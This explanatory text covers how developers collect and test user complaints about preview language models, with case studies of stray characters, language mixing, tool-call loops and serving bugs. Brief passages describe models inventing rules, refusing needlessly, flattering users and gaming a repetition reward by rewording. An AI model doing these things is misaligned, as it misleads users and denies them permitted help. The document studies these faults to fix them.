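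Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each faulty answer, both with and without seeing the user's feedback. In both cases they saw the conversation up to that answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each new answer dealt with the problem. In a separate test, it picked the better of the two new answers without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

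| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, lower than the figures in its tables.)

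Feedback helped both models on both kinds of error. Just telling them that an answer was wrong raised the success rate on planted errors from 86.3% to 89.7% for Gemini and from 49.2% to 59.5% for Qwen. So a thumbs-down can be useful even without an explanation, if the user is right.

The judge's choices are a stronger reason to doubt that models can replace users. When the only difference between two answers was a planted error, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. But models working without feedback tended to polish the style and leave the error in place, and the judge often preferred the polished answer. Models were also less accurate at judging answers whose errors they couldn't fix without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed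 feedback.

This may explain a disagreement with Liu, Zhang and Choi, who had called such feedback a noisy signal. In their tests, an automatic scorer preferred answers rewritten with feedback to answers written from scratch only 48% of the time, and 19% when it wasn't given the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring was at fault. Both groups could be partly right, because feedback that a program collects from logs contains many mistakes, but a complaint that somebody has confirmed can still give a model information it would otherwise have missed.

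The results for real conversations are much less certain than those for planted errors. Judgements of whether an answer had been fixed agreed well with human checks on planted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less on real feedback (kappa 0.24). The test on real feedback also favoured the version with feedback, because success meant doing what the user had asked and only that version had seen the request. If the user was mistaken, obeying them could count as a success. For the planted errors, the model that wrote the feedback knew exactly what was wrong, which real users often don't. The human checkers couldn't guarantee that the new answers introduced no errors, and couldn't reliably compare two long answers because it was too difficult. The study also tested few models and didn't train any of them on the feedback.

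The paper's title is too strong, since Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the errors without help. A developer should run a model critic over a preview's conversations, and stronger models will probably find more errors. But every answer in this experiment had a fault or had drawn a complaint, and the study didn't measure how often a critic would raise a false alarm on the good answers in ordinary conversations. Some facts are also missing from the conversation until the user supplies them, such as whether the program ran on their computer or the landlord accepted the letter.

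## The kinds of fault that users report

Users who complain about a model describe what they saw but rarely know what caused it, so a developer can start by sorting complaints by symptom. One workable list has eight kinds: the wrong language or stray characters, lost context in long conversations, malformed or repeated tool calls, invented facts, needless refusal, an irritating tone or stock phrases, repetition and overlong reasoning, and mistaken identity. The sorting is rough because the same symptom can have different causes, but it is still useful because benchmarks miss each kind in a different way.

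### DeepSeek-V3.1 and its stray character

DeepSeek-V3.1 was an ordinary release. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) reported on 21 August that DeepSeek had optimised the model for Chinese chips and priced it below OpenAI's. DeepSeek's *model card*, the page of facts and instructions that accompanies a downloadable model, reported large gains over the previous version in coding and web search and listed no known faults.

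Users soon found that DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes inserted the Chinese character 极, meaning "extreme", where it made no sense. Someone started a thread on Hugging Face, where DeepSeek publishes its weights, to ask whether others had noticed it.

A stray character that a reader could skip in an essay will break a file path, the address a computer uses to find a file. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a programmer described asking V3.1 to add functions to an existing file. The model often put 极 into the path, so it no longer led to the file. The programmer marked the fault as serious enough to make Cursor unusable.

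DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus on 22 September, about a month after the original V3.1. DeepSeek (2025) thanked users for their feedback and promised "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars". In the new model card, DeepSeek claimed only to have reduced mixed Chinese and English and "occasional abnormal characters". The programmer on the Cursor forum said Terminus had fixed the problem. DeepSeek published no count of stray characters for either version, so outsiders can't tell how common they were or how many remained.

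DeepSeek did publish benchmark scores for both versions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.1 | V3.1-Terminus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (a rating) | 2091 | 2046 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts through many web searches | 30.0 | 38.5 |
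| BrowseComp-zh | The same kind of search on the Chinese web | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 66.0 | 68.4 |
| Terminal-bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 31.3 | 36.7 |

A reader of these figures would conclude that DeepSeek had improved the model as an agent, and wouldn't know that its language had needed repair. The MMLU-Pro score changed by only 0.2 points. That benchmark is scored only on the letter the model chooses, so stray characters in an explanation don't affect the result. The Decoder's report on the update also highlighted the gains in tool use and the lower score on the Chinese web.

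Even the agent scores are hard to interpret. DeepSeek changed the search agent's instructions and tools at the same time as the model, so those changes may account for some of the rise on BrowseComp. The language repair may also have raised the coding scores a little, because an agent that can't open a file is likely to fail the task. The table gives no way to separate these effects. Counting unwanted Chinese characters in replies to English requests would have measured the repair directly.

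The fault may also be older than V3.1. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, the Hugging Face user alexchenyu described the same character appearing in English text from a compressed copy of an earlier DeepSeek model, after prompts of more than 50,000 tokens. The user blamed the compression. Machine Heart's *Why GPT‑5 Models Keep Talking About Goblins* instead attributes the fault in V3.1 to unclean training data, from which the model learned to treat 极 as a signal to stop or change language. However, that article dates the fault to 2023, two years before V3.1 existed, so it's not a very reliable source. DeepSeek's announcement gave no cause. If V3.1 inherited the fault, a developer who compared V3.1 only with its predecessor might have seen no change and concluded that nothing was wrong.

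### Why reasoning models mix languages

The other half of the complaint about V3.1 was that it mixed Chinese and English. Such mixing is common in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) studies it in DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained to imitate R1, and models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. It tests them on logic puzzles at seven levels of difficulty in six languages, and on exam questions from 18 subjects in 15 languages.

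A program identified the language of each line of the models' reasoning. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the mixture,

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of lines in language *i*. Reasoning entirely in one language scores 0. If half the lines are in English, 30% in Chinese and 20% in French, the score is 1.03 with natural logarithms.

The models mostly kept to one language when the question was in English or Chinese. Questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese led to much more mixing, usually with English or Chinese. Harder questions also led to more mixing. For the largest of the models that imitate R1, the mixing score rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high school level and 0.39 at college level.

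To see where the mixing came from, Wang and colleagues used a *logit lens*, a method that treats the model's intermediate calculations as predictions of the next token. While the same large model worked on Hindi puzzles, these early predictions were mostly in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. On harder puzzles, the share of Latin script rose in both the internal predictions and the written reasoning. The model seems to do much of its work in English-like text and to write more of it when the problem is hard. The researchers didn't trace this preference to particular training data. Because both shares rise with difficulty, they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

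Wang and colleagues also tested whether mixing languages does harm. When they restricted three models to reasoning in the Latin alphabet, accuracy on the Hindi puzzles rose by 44% to 115% relative to its original level. Forcing the models to reason in Hindi script gave the worst results. A developer that removes every foreign word from a model's reasoning could therefore make it worse at the task. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed worse after being rewarded for keeping to one language, although another group that Wang and colleagues cite found that answers to logic problems were more accurate without mixing.

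Benchmarks rarely detect this mixing because the final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, but people who read the reasoning will notice it. The study also doesn't account for the stray 极. A line-by-line test would probably still count a long English line with a single Chinese character as English, and a model's preference for certain languages doesn't explain why it would put that character in a file path.

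### Unwanted Spanish from Gemini

A whole answer in the wrong language is easier to notice, but it can be hard to reproduce. In *Language Issue in gemini-2.5-flash-lite-preview-09-2025*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that a preview model sometimes summarised English documents in Spanish, despite a request for English. The user had reported the same behaviour in March 2025 with an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and believed the old fault had returned. This is one person's report, and nobody in the thread established that the two faults had the same cause.

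A Google employee asked for the prompts, tried them, and got only English from the preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did see the fault in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user then published the documents that had triggered the fault. The description of the fault also changed during the thread. At first the unwanted language was always Spanish, but later it could be Italian or a mixture. A file that had triggered the fault "100% of the time" turned out to need two or three attempts.

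If the fault shows up once in two or three attempts, a single try will give a normal answer 50% to 67% of the time. The user also ran the larger September preview five times, got English every time, and concluded that only the Lite version had the fault. If the larger model had the fault just as often, five clean runs would still happen 3% to 13% of the time. The five runs are therefore fair evidence for the user's conclusion, but ten or twenty would have been much better.

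A summarization benchmark could easily miss this fault. It might not include a document that triggers it, and a grader that checks only for the main facts could accept a good summary in Spanish.

### Lost context and broken tool calls

The Claude Code bug of March 2026, which kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, is unusually clear evidence of lost context because Anthropic found and published the cause. Public complaints are usually harder to interpret. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and public discussion up to 1 October 2026, describes a Chinese forum thread from July in which users said that ChatGPT's recommendations changed from one follow-up question to the next. The model might have lost track of what the user had told it, or it might have changed its advice for a good reason, such as a new detail in the follow-up.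 The discussion also didn't identify which model had answered.

Some faults appear only in very long conversations. One user of the preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro reported that lines of dialogue and praise kept recurring over roughly 500 messages of role-play. Any one of those lines would probably look fine to a grader. The user didn't publish the full transcript, so a developer would have struggled to find where the repetition began.

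Tool calls fail more visibly because software has to read them. DeepSeek required each V3.1 call to match the name of an available tool exactly and to give the details in JSON, a strict data format. In the titles of Hugging Face threads, users reported calls to tools that didn't exist, garbled output during complicated calls, and unreliable calling over several turns. Users of other models, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, have seen valid calls repeat for no reason.

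DeepSeek measured V3.1's coding score with its own internal agent software. Users connect the model to many other programs, each with its own tools and instructions, and in one thread a user asked whether anyone had managed to connect it to Claude Code. A good score in the developer's software is weak evidence that tool calls will work in somebody else's. Benchmarks of this kind also usually record only whether the agent finished the task. An agent that makes nine useless calls before the right one gets the same mark as an agent that makes only the right one, but the user has to wait and pay for all ten.

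### Invented facts and needless refusals

In May 2026 a user of the Chinese site Zhihu asked DeepSeek's V4 preview only to extract the rules from a set of documents. According to Wu and colleagues, the model produced an elaborate plan that included rules the documents didn't contain. The user didn't simply dislike the model, and still preferred V4 Pro for complicated work across several documents.

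SimpleQA, a common test of factual accuracy, asks short questions that each have one correct answer. DeepSeek reported a score of 93.4% for V3.1, and one Hugging Face user asked whether the figure was a typo. DeepSeek had listed it under search agents, meaning that the model could look things up. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the model invents facts without a search tool, and web search doesn't help with rules in a company's private documents. A test of the Zhihu user's task has to check every rule in the answer against those documents, because a model that adds five invented rules can still get full marks if the grader checks only that the real ones are there.

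Needless refusal is harder to define, because users and developers may disagree about which refusals are needless. One Hugging Face thread about V3.1 is titled "This model's censorship is insane". The Decoder notes that DeepSeek's models are subject to Chinese state censorship on political topics. If the user ran into that censorship, the model was probably behaving as its developer intended, and more feedback would probably not change it. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted to hear about legitimate security work that GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked.

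Safety scores can improve as needless refusals increase. A test made up only of dangerous requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. To measure needless refusals, a developer also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a novelist's question about how a character might pick a lock. Ordinary benchmarks contain few of these because they are mostly designed to test whether the model can answer.

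### Tone and stock phrases

Users also complain about answers that are correct but tiresome to read. Wu and colleagues define a *verbal tic* as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Their examples include routine praise for ordinary questions, forced contrasts and repeated offers of further help. The goblins in GPT-5.1 would fit this definition. Users in the Cursor forum's release thread for xAI's Grok 4.7 described long preambles, a forced rhythm and strained metaphors. Users of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash complained about invented expressions and convoluted sentences, though the same discussion included praise for several technical tasks that the model had completed.

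Benchmarks that score only correctness miss strained metaphors, just as they missed the goblins. Developers can ask people or another model to rate the writing, but a tic is a pattern across many answers, and a rater who sees one answer at a time may find nothing wrong. For example, many people would be pleased to be told once that they had asked a great question, but would find it annoying after many repetitions.

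User reports are useful for discovering tics, but they don't reliably show how common those tics are. Wu and colleagues collected 28 discussions and reviews from 14 sites and publications, and declined to estimate the frequency of any tic from them. Nobody knows how many conversations the people posting had, or how many other users noticed nothing. Forum posts also influence each other, and most leave out the full prompt and any instructions the user gave about style.

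People also disagree about the same model. One person praised Gemini 3.8's practical, readable English but didn't say which version of it they had used. Another liked Gemini 3.8 Flash for coding but found its advice moralising. Both could be right, because they wanted different things from it.

Wu and colleagues propose two measurements for checking a suspected tic. The first is the share of replies that contain the pattern. The second is the share that contain it where it isn't needed:

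*I* = replies containing the pattern / all replies examined

*U* = replies containing at least one unnecessary use / all replies examined

Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies begin by reassuring the user, and reviewers judge the reassurance unnecessary in 50 of them. Then *I* is 20% and *U* is 5%. A developer that looked only at *I* might train the model to stop reassuring people, including the 150 for whom it was appropriate. Measuring *U* takes much more effort, because someone has to read each reply in context and reviewers won't always agree. The count also has to allow for length, since a longer reply is more likely to contain any given phrase.

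Counting phrases won't measure the kind of sycophancy that OpenAI saw in GPT-4o, because a model can endorse a false belief in plain language. But changes in tone can affect accuracy. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who retrained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. When users report that a new model has become gushing, the developer should therefore test its factual accuracy as well as its tone.

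### Faults the developer already knew about

Some developers list a preview's known faults when they release it. Alibaba's Qwen team did so with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that Willison (2024) described in *QwQ* on 27 November 2024. The model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, opened with four limitations. The model could switch languages unexpectedly and could reason in circles without reaching an answer. It needed stronger safety measures, and it was weaker at common sense and the finer points of language than at mathematics and coding. Qwen had also mentioned inconsistent technical terms in an earlier, longer wording.

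The final QwQ-32B followed in March 2025. Its card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, omits the list of limitations, but its advice on settings shows that one of the faults remained. Qwen told users not to use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, "to avoid endless repetitions". Once a model has written the same sentence twice, a third copy may well be the most likely continuation, so under greedy decoding the model keeps repeating it. Qwen recommended letting the model choose at random among several likely tokens instead.

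Later instructions for the model on Hugging Face include another remedy, a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, with the caution that a high penalty may cause occasional language mixing and slightly worse results. The mixing makes sense if the model can use either an English or a Chinese word for the same thing, because penalizing the English word makes the Chinese one relatively more likely. A user who raises the penalty to fix one fault on the preview's list can therefore bring back another.

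Not everyone followed the advice, or found it sufficient. Unsloth wrote *QwQ-32B*, a guide to running the final model, in response to people who were getting endless output and many repetitions. Some complaints had causes outside the model. On 6 March the user chizhu reported in *【乱码问题】输入约1w长度,输出超过1000长度,结尾部分会乱码。稳定复现!* that long inputs reliably produced answers with garbled endings. Another user replied that updating the software that runs the model and changing two of its settings would fix the problem.

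An average score hides endless reasoning because the benchmark counts a loop as one wrong answer, the same as a slip in arithmetic, even though the user might have waited twenty minutes for it. Developers also tend to run benchmarks with their recommended settings, which are chosen to prevent loops. Researchers sometimes exclude these cases too. Wang and colleagues analysed only reasoning that reached a final answer, which suited a study of language but left out the failures that QwQ users complained about. The Swiss Apertus models have had trouble with a more severe form, *degeneration*, in which the output collapses into repetition or nonsense.

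Ring-1T-preview, a trillion-parameter model released in September 2025 by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, had a similar list of faults. TechNode (2025) reported that it scored 92.6 on AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, close to GPT-5's 94.6. Ant's model-building group, inclusionAI, published the weights while training continued. The model's card, *Ring-1T-preview, Deep Thinking, No Waiting*, lists language mixing, repetitive reasoning and "identity misperception", and asks the public for feedback.

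A model with mistaken identity gives the wrong answer when asked what it is or who made it. This could embarrass a company that has put the model into a product under the company's own name. Ring's developers gave it no training about its identity so that other people could name it. Their sample code begins by telling the model that it is Ling, an assistant created by inclusionAI, so anyone who copies the code is less likely to see the fault. A mathematics benchmark won't reveal it either, because the problems don't involve the model's identity.

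The final Ring-1T came with a technical report in October, the Ling Team's *Every Step Evolves* (2025). The model placed second on ArenaHard v2, a test meant to reflect which answers people prefer, with a win rate of 81.59%. But its developers acknowledged that identity confusion and language mixing remained. They called these minor issues and blamed impure data and too little regularisation (limits on how closely a model fits its training data). They planned to clean the data for later versions. They no longer list repetitive reasoning as a limitation, though that doesn't prove they fixed it.

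The faults on these two lists are broad, and a team would find them while testing its own model on hard problems. Users of V3.1 and the Gemini preview supplied details that the lists lack, such as the exact character and the kind of edit that produced it, or the document that triggered the Spanish. An engineer can start work much more easily from these details than from the words "language mixing".

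Listing a preview's faults warned users what to expect but did not guarantee that the developer would fix them. Two of the three faults listed for Ring's preview remained in the final model, and people who ran the final QwQ-32B still encountered the loops that Qwen had described in November. DeepSeek, which had listed no faults, addressed its users' complaint within about a month. Three models are too few to show that complaints get faster results than a developer's own list. The faults also differ in how clearly they need fixing. A stray character in a file path is always wrong, but a model that slips into English while working on a Hindi puzzle may be more likely to solve it.

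## Finding the cause and turning a complaint into a test

Even a detailed report describes only a symptom, so the developer still has to find the cause. It may be in the model's weights or in the prompt, which includes the product's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It may also be in the *tool framework*, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its calls, or in the *serving software*, which runs the model on the company's machines and whose faults can't be fixed by retraining the model.

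### Reproducing the fault

The engineer first needs the exact conversation and settings. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the model's exact name and version, the time, the interface, the standing instructions, the whole conversation and the reasoning setting. The record should also include settings such as *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. For downloaded weights, it should include the file version, any compression, the serving software and the chat template, which arranges messages into the text the model reads. It should include default settings too, because the developer may change them later.

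Few users supply this much, but one came close in a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*. The model occasionally called one tool endlessly with the same inputs when the user had also asked for an answer in a fixed data format. The user gave engineers enough to start work, naming the model and the two interfaces where this happened, listing the temperature and random seed, and adding that loops seemed rarer with reasoning switched off.

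The next step is to run the request several more times. In the invented example of the tenant whose shortened letter said 13 March instead of 3 March, suppose the engineer runs her request 20 times with the original settings and the date changes in 6 of them, or 30%. As with Gemini's unwanted Spanish, a few correct runs after changing a setting are weak evidence that the change fixed the problem. If the error rate were still 30%, five correct letters in a row would occur 17% of the time, but 20 in a row would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

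### Changing one thing at a time

Once the fault appears reliably, the engineer changes one part of the system and keeps the rest the same.

| What the engineer changes | What to suspect if the fault disappears |
|---|---|
| The standing instructions or earlier messages | The prompt |
| The program that runs the tools | The tool framework |
| The software or hardware that runs the model | The serving software |
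| The model, by going back to the previous version | The weights |

In the tenant's case, suppose the date still changes in 5 of 20 letters without the standing instructions and in 7 of 20 on different serving software, but in none of 20 with the previous model. The new weights are then the most likely cause.

A fault in Google's open Gemma 4 models also appears to come from the weights. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the models for long factual lists, such as all 88 constellations. The models fell into loops in up to 7 of 8 attempts. Rewording the request did not stop the loops, and neither did most changes to how the software picks tokens, so the researchers tried editing a few components inside the model.

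Malformed tool calls can be easier to stop. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* describes a setting in vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, that restricts a model to tokens that keep the call in the required format. Ubicloud, which sells hosting for such models, says this makes the format correct 100% of the time with newer Kimi and DeepSeek models. But a repair in the serving software doesn't prove that the fault began there, because the model's weights may still give a high probability to malformed calls that the software now blocks.

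Causes can also combine, as in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026), by an engineer at the software company Funnel. Funnel randomly assigned tasks on its data platform to either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task, and Opus averaged 11. GLM repeated a successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows. Some of Funnel's saved instructions also mentioned tables that didn't exist.

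Opus handled most of these problems, so swapping the models would suggest that GLM's weights were at fault. But making the tool explain its 20-row limit might also have ended the loop, which would suggest that the framework was at fault. The engineer can separate these causes by testing both models with the old tool and with the corrected one. If the corrected tool stops GLM's loops, the company can fix its own platform that day, but GLM's developer still has a reason to train the model to notice when it is making no progress.

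### Repeated tool calls in MiMo-V2.6-Pro

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro as an ordinary release on 22 September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reports that it scored higher than any other open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, which is run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model also tended to repeat tool calls. On 25 September Xiaomi replaced the model behind its API with a version meant to repeat itself less, and two days later it published a diagnosis, which Wu and colleagues summarise.

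The new version kept the old name. An engineer who tested "MiMo-V2.6-Pro" on 26 September to check a complaint from the 24th would have been testing a different model, and might have concluded that the user was wrong. A complaint record therefore needs the time as well as the model's name.

Xiaomi counted a repetition when the model called the same tool more than once with the same arguments in a single response. It first put the arguments into a standard form so that trivial differences in how the model wrote them wouldn't hide a match. The repetition rate varied between agent frameworks, so testing only in the developer's own software isn't enough. The variation doesn't show that the frameworks caused the fault, since the same weights may be more prone to it under some instructions than others.

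Xiaomi's count leaves out calls with nearly identical details and calls that repeat from one response to the next. If GLM made each of its 254 queries after seeing the result of the last, the count would probably have missed most of them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI suggests a rule for that kind of loop in the documentation for its Kimi models. When a model makes the same call three times in a row, the framework can add a reminder to the conversation, with stronger reminders after five and eight. The rule applies only if the results show no new progress, because some repetition is useful, such as when an agent has to keep checking whether a long job has finished.

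Wu and colleagues found no independent reproduction of Xiaomi's results. The company's account is still useful because it defines the fault precisely enough for others to count its occurrences.

### Three overlapping faults on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic had a harder problem in August and September 2025, when three faults in its serving software overlapped. The weights of its Claude models hadn't changed.

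| What went wrong | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic corrected the routing from 4 September |
| A faulty setting made very unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in English text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
| A bug could drop the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and Opus on 12 September |

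Users began reporting problems in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but the company didn't immediately connect them with such a routine change. It had no clear way to match reports to recent changes, and the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates.

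Comparing platforms could have helped find the cause, because the stray characters and the dropped tokens affected Anthropic's own service but not the same models on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. When the weights are the same and only one platform has the fault, the engineer should look at how that platform runs the model.

The dropped tokens show how hard it can be to reproduce a failure, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The serving software picks each new token from the few most likely candidates. To save time, Anthropic used a method that found these candidates only approximately. On some of its chips, the method occasionally returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether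 engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

In December 2024, the company noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed the deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding.

Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. For Opus 3, it acted on user reports that were consistent with the bug. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 on 12 September and declared the incident resolved on 17 September. Waiting for proof would have made little sense, because the change was easy to undo and leaving it in place could harm users.

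Privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones users haven't sent in as feedback. The engineers often couldn't read the failed exchanges they needed. A developer planning a preview can prepare for this by giving users a button that sends the conversation and its settings along with the complaint.

The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also built evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems its customers use. Testing the model on a separate research machine can't catch requests that go to the wrong server.

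### Finding the training step in Apertus

When the weights are the most likely cause, the developer can look for the training step that introduced the fault by giving the same requests to the copy of the model saved after each step and finding where the answers get worse. Outsiders can do this with Apertus 1.5, because Xu and colleagues published the copies saved after the main stages of post-training. The Swiss Apertus project made version 1.5 by further training the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models it had released as Apertus 1.0 in September 2025.

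The smaller model's score on a test of finding information in texts of 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3 after supervised fine-tuning on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Its scores on short texts didn't change, so testing only short requests would have missed the drop. By comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, the team identified the step that caused the drop, and they added a stage of training on long documents.

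Apertus 1.5 also produced degenerate outputs. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the share of degenerate test outputs fell from 1.7% to 0.6% for the smaller model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger one.

In benchmark scores, degeneration can look like a different fault. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained versions of the smaller model on the same requests and answers, with and without written reasoning before the answers. The reasoning raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered scores on two tests of following instructions by 12 to 14 points. Most of the loss came from the roughly one in four cases where the reasoning fell into repetition and never finished. Somebody who saw only the scores would probably have tried to teach the model to follow instructions better, although the repetition needed to be fixed first.

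The step where a fault appears isn't always its cause. The last stage of training for Apertus 1.5 teaches the model to follow the project's charter, a published set of principles. When the team tried this stage on the larger model, it got worse at mathematics, so they blamed the training method and left the stage out of the release. They later discovered that they had also configured the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, differently from the stage before. With matching settings, the training was stable. Charter alignment improved by 2.4% and coding by 1.1%, while chat fell by 1.2%.

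Serving software can also distort this kind of comparison. Xu and colleagues warn that small differences in prompt formatting, or errors in converting a saved model between file formats, can silently shift scores. Because their two serving programs don't produce numerically identical results, Xu and colleagues never mix them within one series of scores. Otherwise, a change of software between two stages could look like an effect of training.

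### Measuring repetition

To compare later candidates, the developer needs a rule that turns "it keeps repeating itself" into a number. A common one counts *n-grams*, sequences of *n* words in a row. With sequences of four words, the repetition ratio is

*R* = 1 − (distinct four-word sequences / all four-word sequences)

Suppose a model writes "the lake is cold" three times, for 12 words in total. A four-word sequence can start at any of the first nine words, so there are nine sequences. Only four are distinct: "the lake is cold", "lake is cold the", "is cold the lake" and "cold the lake is". The ratio is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. A text that never repeats a four-word sequence scores 0, and a long loop scores close to 1.

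Harmless text can score just as high. Suppose a teacher asks for the practice sentence "The museum is open from nine to five on Monday" written out for each day of the week. The answer has 67 four-word sequences, of which 31 are distinct, so it scores 0.54. Songs with a chorus and contracts with standard clauses also score high.

The ratio also misses obvious faults. One kind of Gemma 4 loop is a list that ends up repeating one answer. If a model asked for the constellations writes "1 Orion 2 Orion 3 Orion" and so on up to 88, no four-word sequence repeats because the numbers keep changing, so the ratio is 0. If the program removes the numbers first, the list becomes 88 copies of "Orion" and scores 0.99. Removing numbers won't help if a model makes the same point five times in different words or writes nonsense that doesn't repeat.

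Length also matters, because adding the three sentences about the lake to the end of a good 2,000-word answer raises its ratio by only about 0.002. To catch them, the developer can calculate the ratio for each stretch of, say, 100 words and keep the highest value. For languages such as Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, the developer has to count characters or tokens instead.

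The developer then needs a threshold for the ratio. People can read a few hundred answers and mark the faulty ones, and the developer can choose the value that best separates those from the rest. Answers near the threshold still need a human reader or a grading model.

A complete test specifies the requests, the settings, the number of attempts, the measure and the worst result that still passes. To test for changed dates, the requests should include the tenant's letter, with her personal details replaced, and many variations with other dates, languages and lengths. They should also include requests to correct a date, so that a model can't pass by never changing one. If the fault used to affect 1.5% of shortened texts, 200 correct answers out of 200 are little evidence of a fix, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be 1.5%. With 600 out of 600, the upper limit falls to 0.5%.

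### When training targets the test

A test made from complaints can exaggerate progress even if nobody trains the model to pass it. Users complain about conversations that went wrong, and some of those went wrong by chance. In the example above, the model that failed the tenant's request got the date right in 14 of 20 later attempts. A developer that runs each complaint once on a new candidate might therefore count a pass as an improvement when the old model would also have passed on a retry. Running both models on the same requests, with the same number of attempts, avoids this mistake.

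A larger problem arises when the developer uses the test to improve the model. Suppose it writes correct answers for the 40 complaints about changed dates and trains the next candidate on them, and the candidate then gets all 40 right. The candidate may have learned to copy dates carefully in general, or only in letters about boilers and exams, and the developer can't tell which from the score. The score is evidence about other conversations only if the developer hasn't used these 40 to improve the model.

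Keeping the complaints out of the training data only partly solves this, because a team that picks the version with the best score still favours one that happens to suit those 40 requests. Rewarding a low repetition ratio has a similar weakness, because a model can keep looping and still earn the reward by rewording each round.

Fresh conversations can show whether the repair is general. In the invented preview, a program found changed dates in the responses to 30 of 2,000 randomly chosen requests to shorten a text. The developer can draw another 2,000 such requests from conversations not used in the training. If the new candidate changes a date in 26 of them, the small drop could easily be chance. If it changes a date in only 3, the repair probably works beyond the training examples.

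In OpenAI's replay tests, ordinary conversations predicted the direction of large changes far better than requests that earlier models had handled badly. This is some evidence for preferring ordinary conversations. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training against the old failures, but it is a good reason not to treat a collection of failures as a sample of normal use.

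Xu and colleagues tracked a separate set of benchmarks while developing Apertus 1.5 to see whether their training was improving only the scores they watched most closely. They also stopped counting a test of legal exam questions as independent because a small part of it had gone into the training data. Wu and colleagues similarly advise researchers to find a verbal tic in one sample and measure it in another.

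For a preview, the developer should set some conversations aside for testing before anyone reads the complaints. It should keep each user's conversations in the same group, because a tenant who writes to her landlord in May may well write again in June. The reserved conversations become less useful as a test each time the team looks at the results and adjusts the model, because the team's choices then depend a little more on that sample. The team therefore needs new conversations for the next round. It can collect them by continuing the preview with the corrected model, which may also reveal faults that the correction introduced.

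The original test is still worth running on every candidate. Passing it is now only weak evidence of how the model behaves in other conversations, but a model that fails on examples it trained on clearly still has the fault.

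## Correcting the fault in later training

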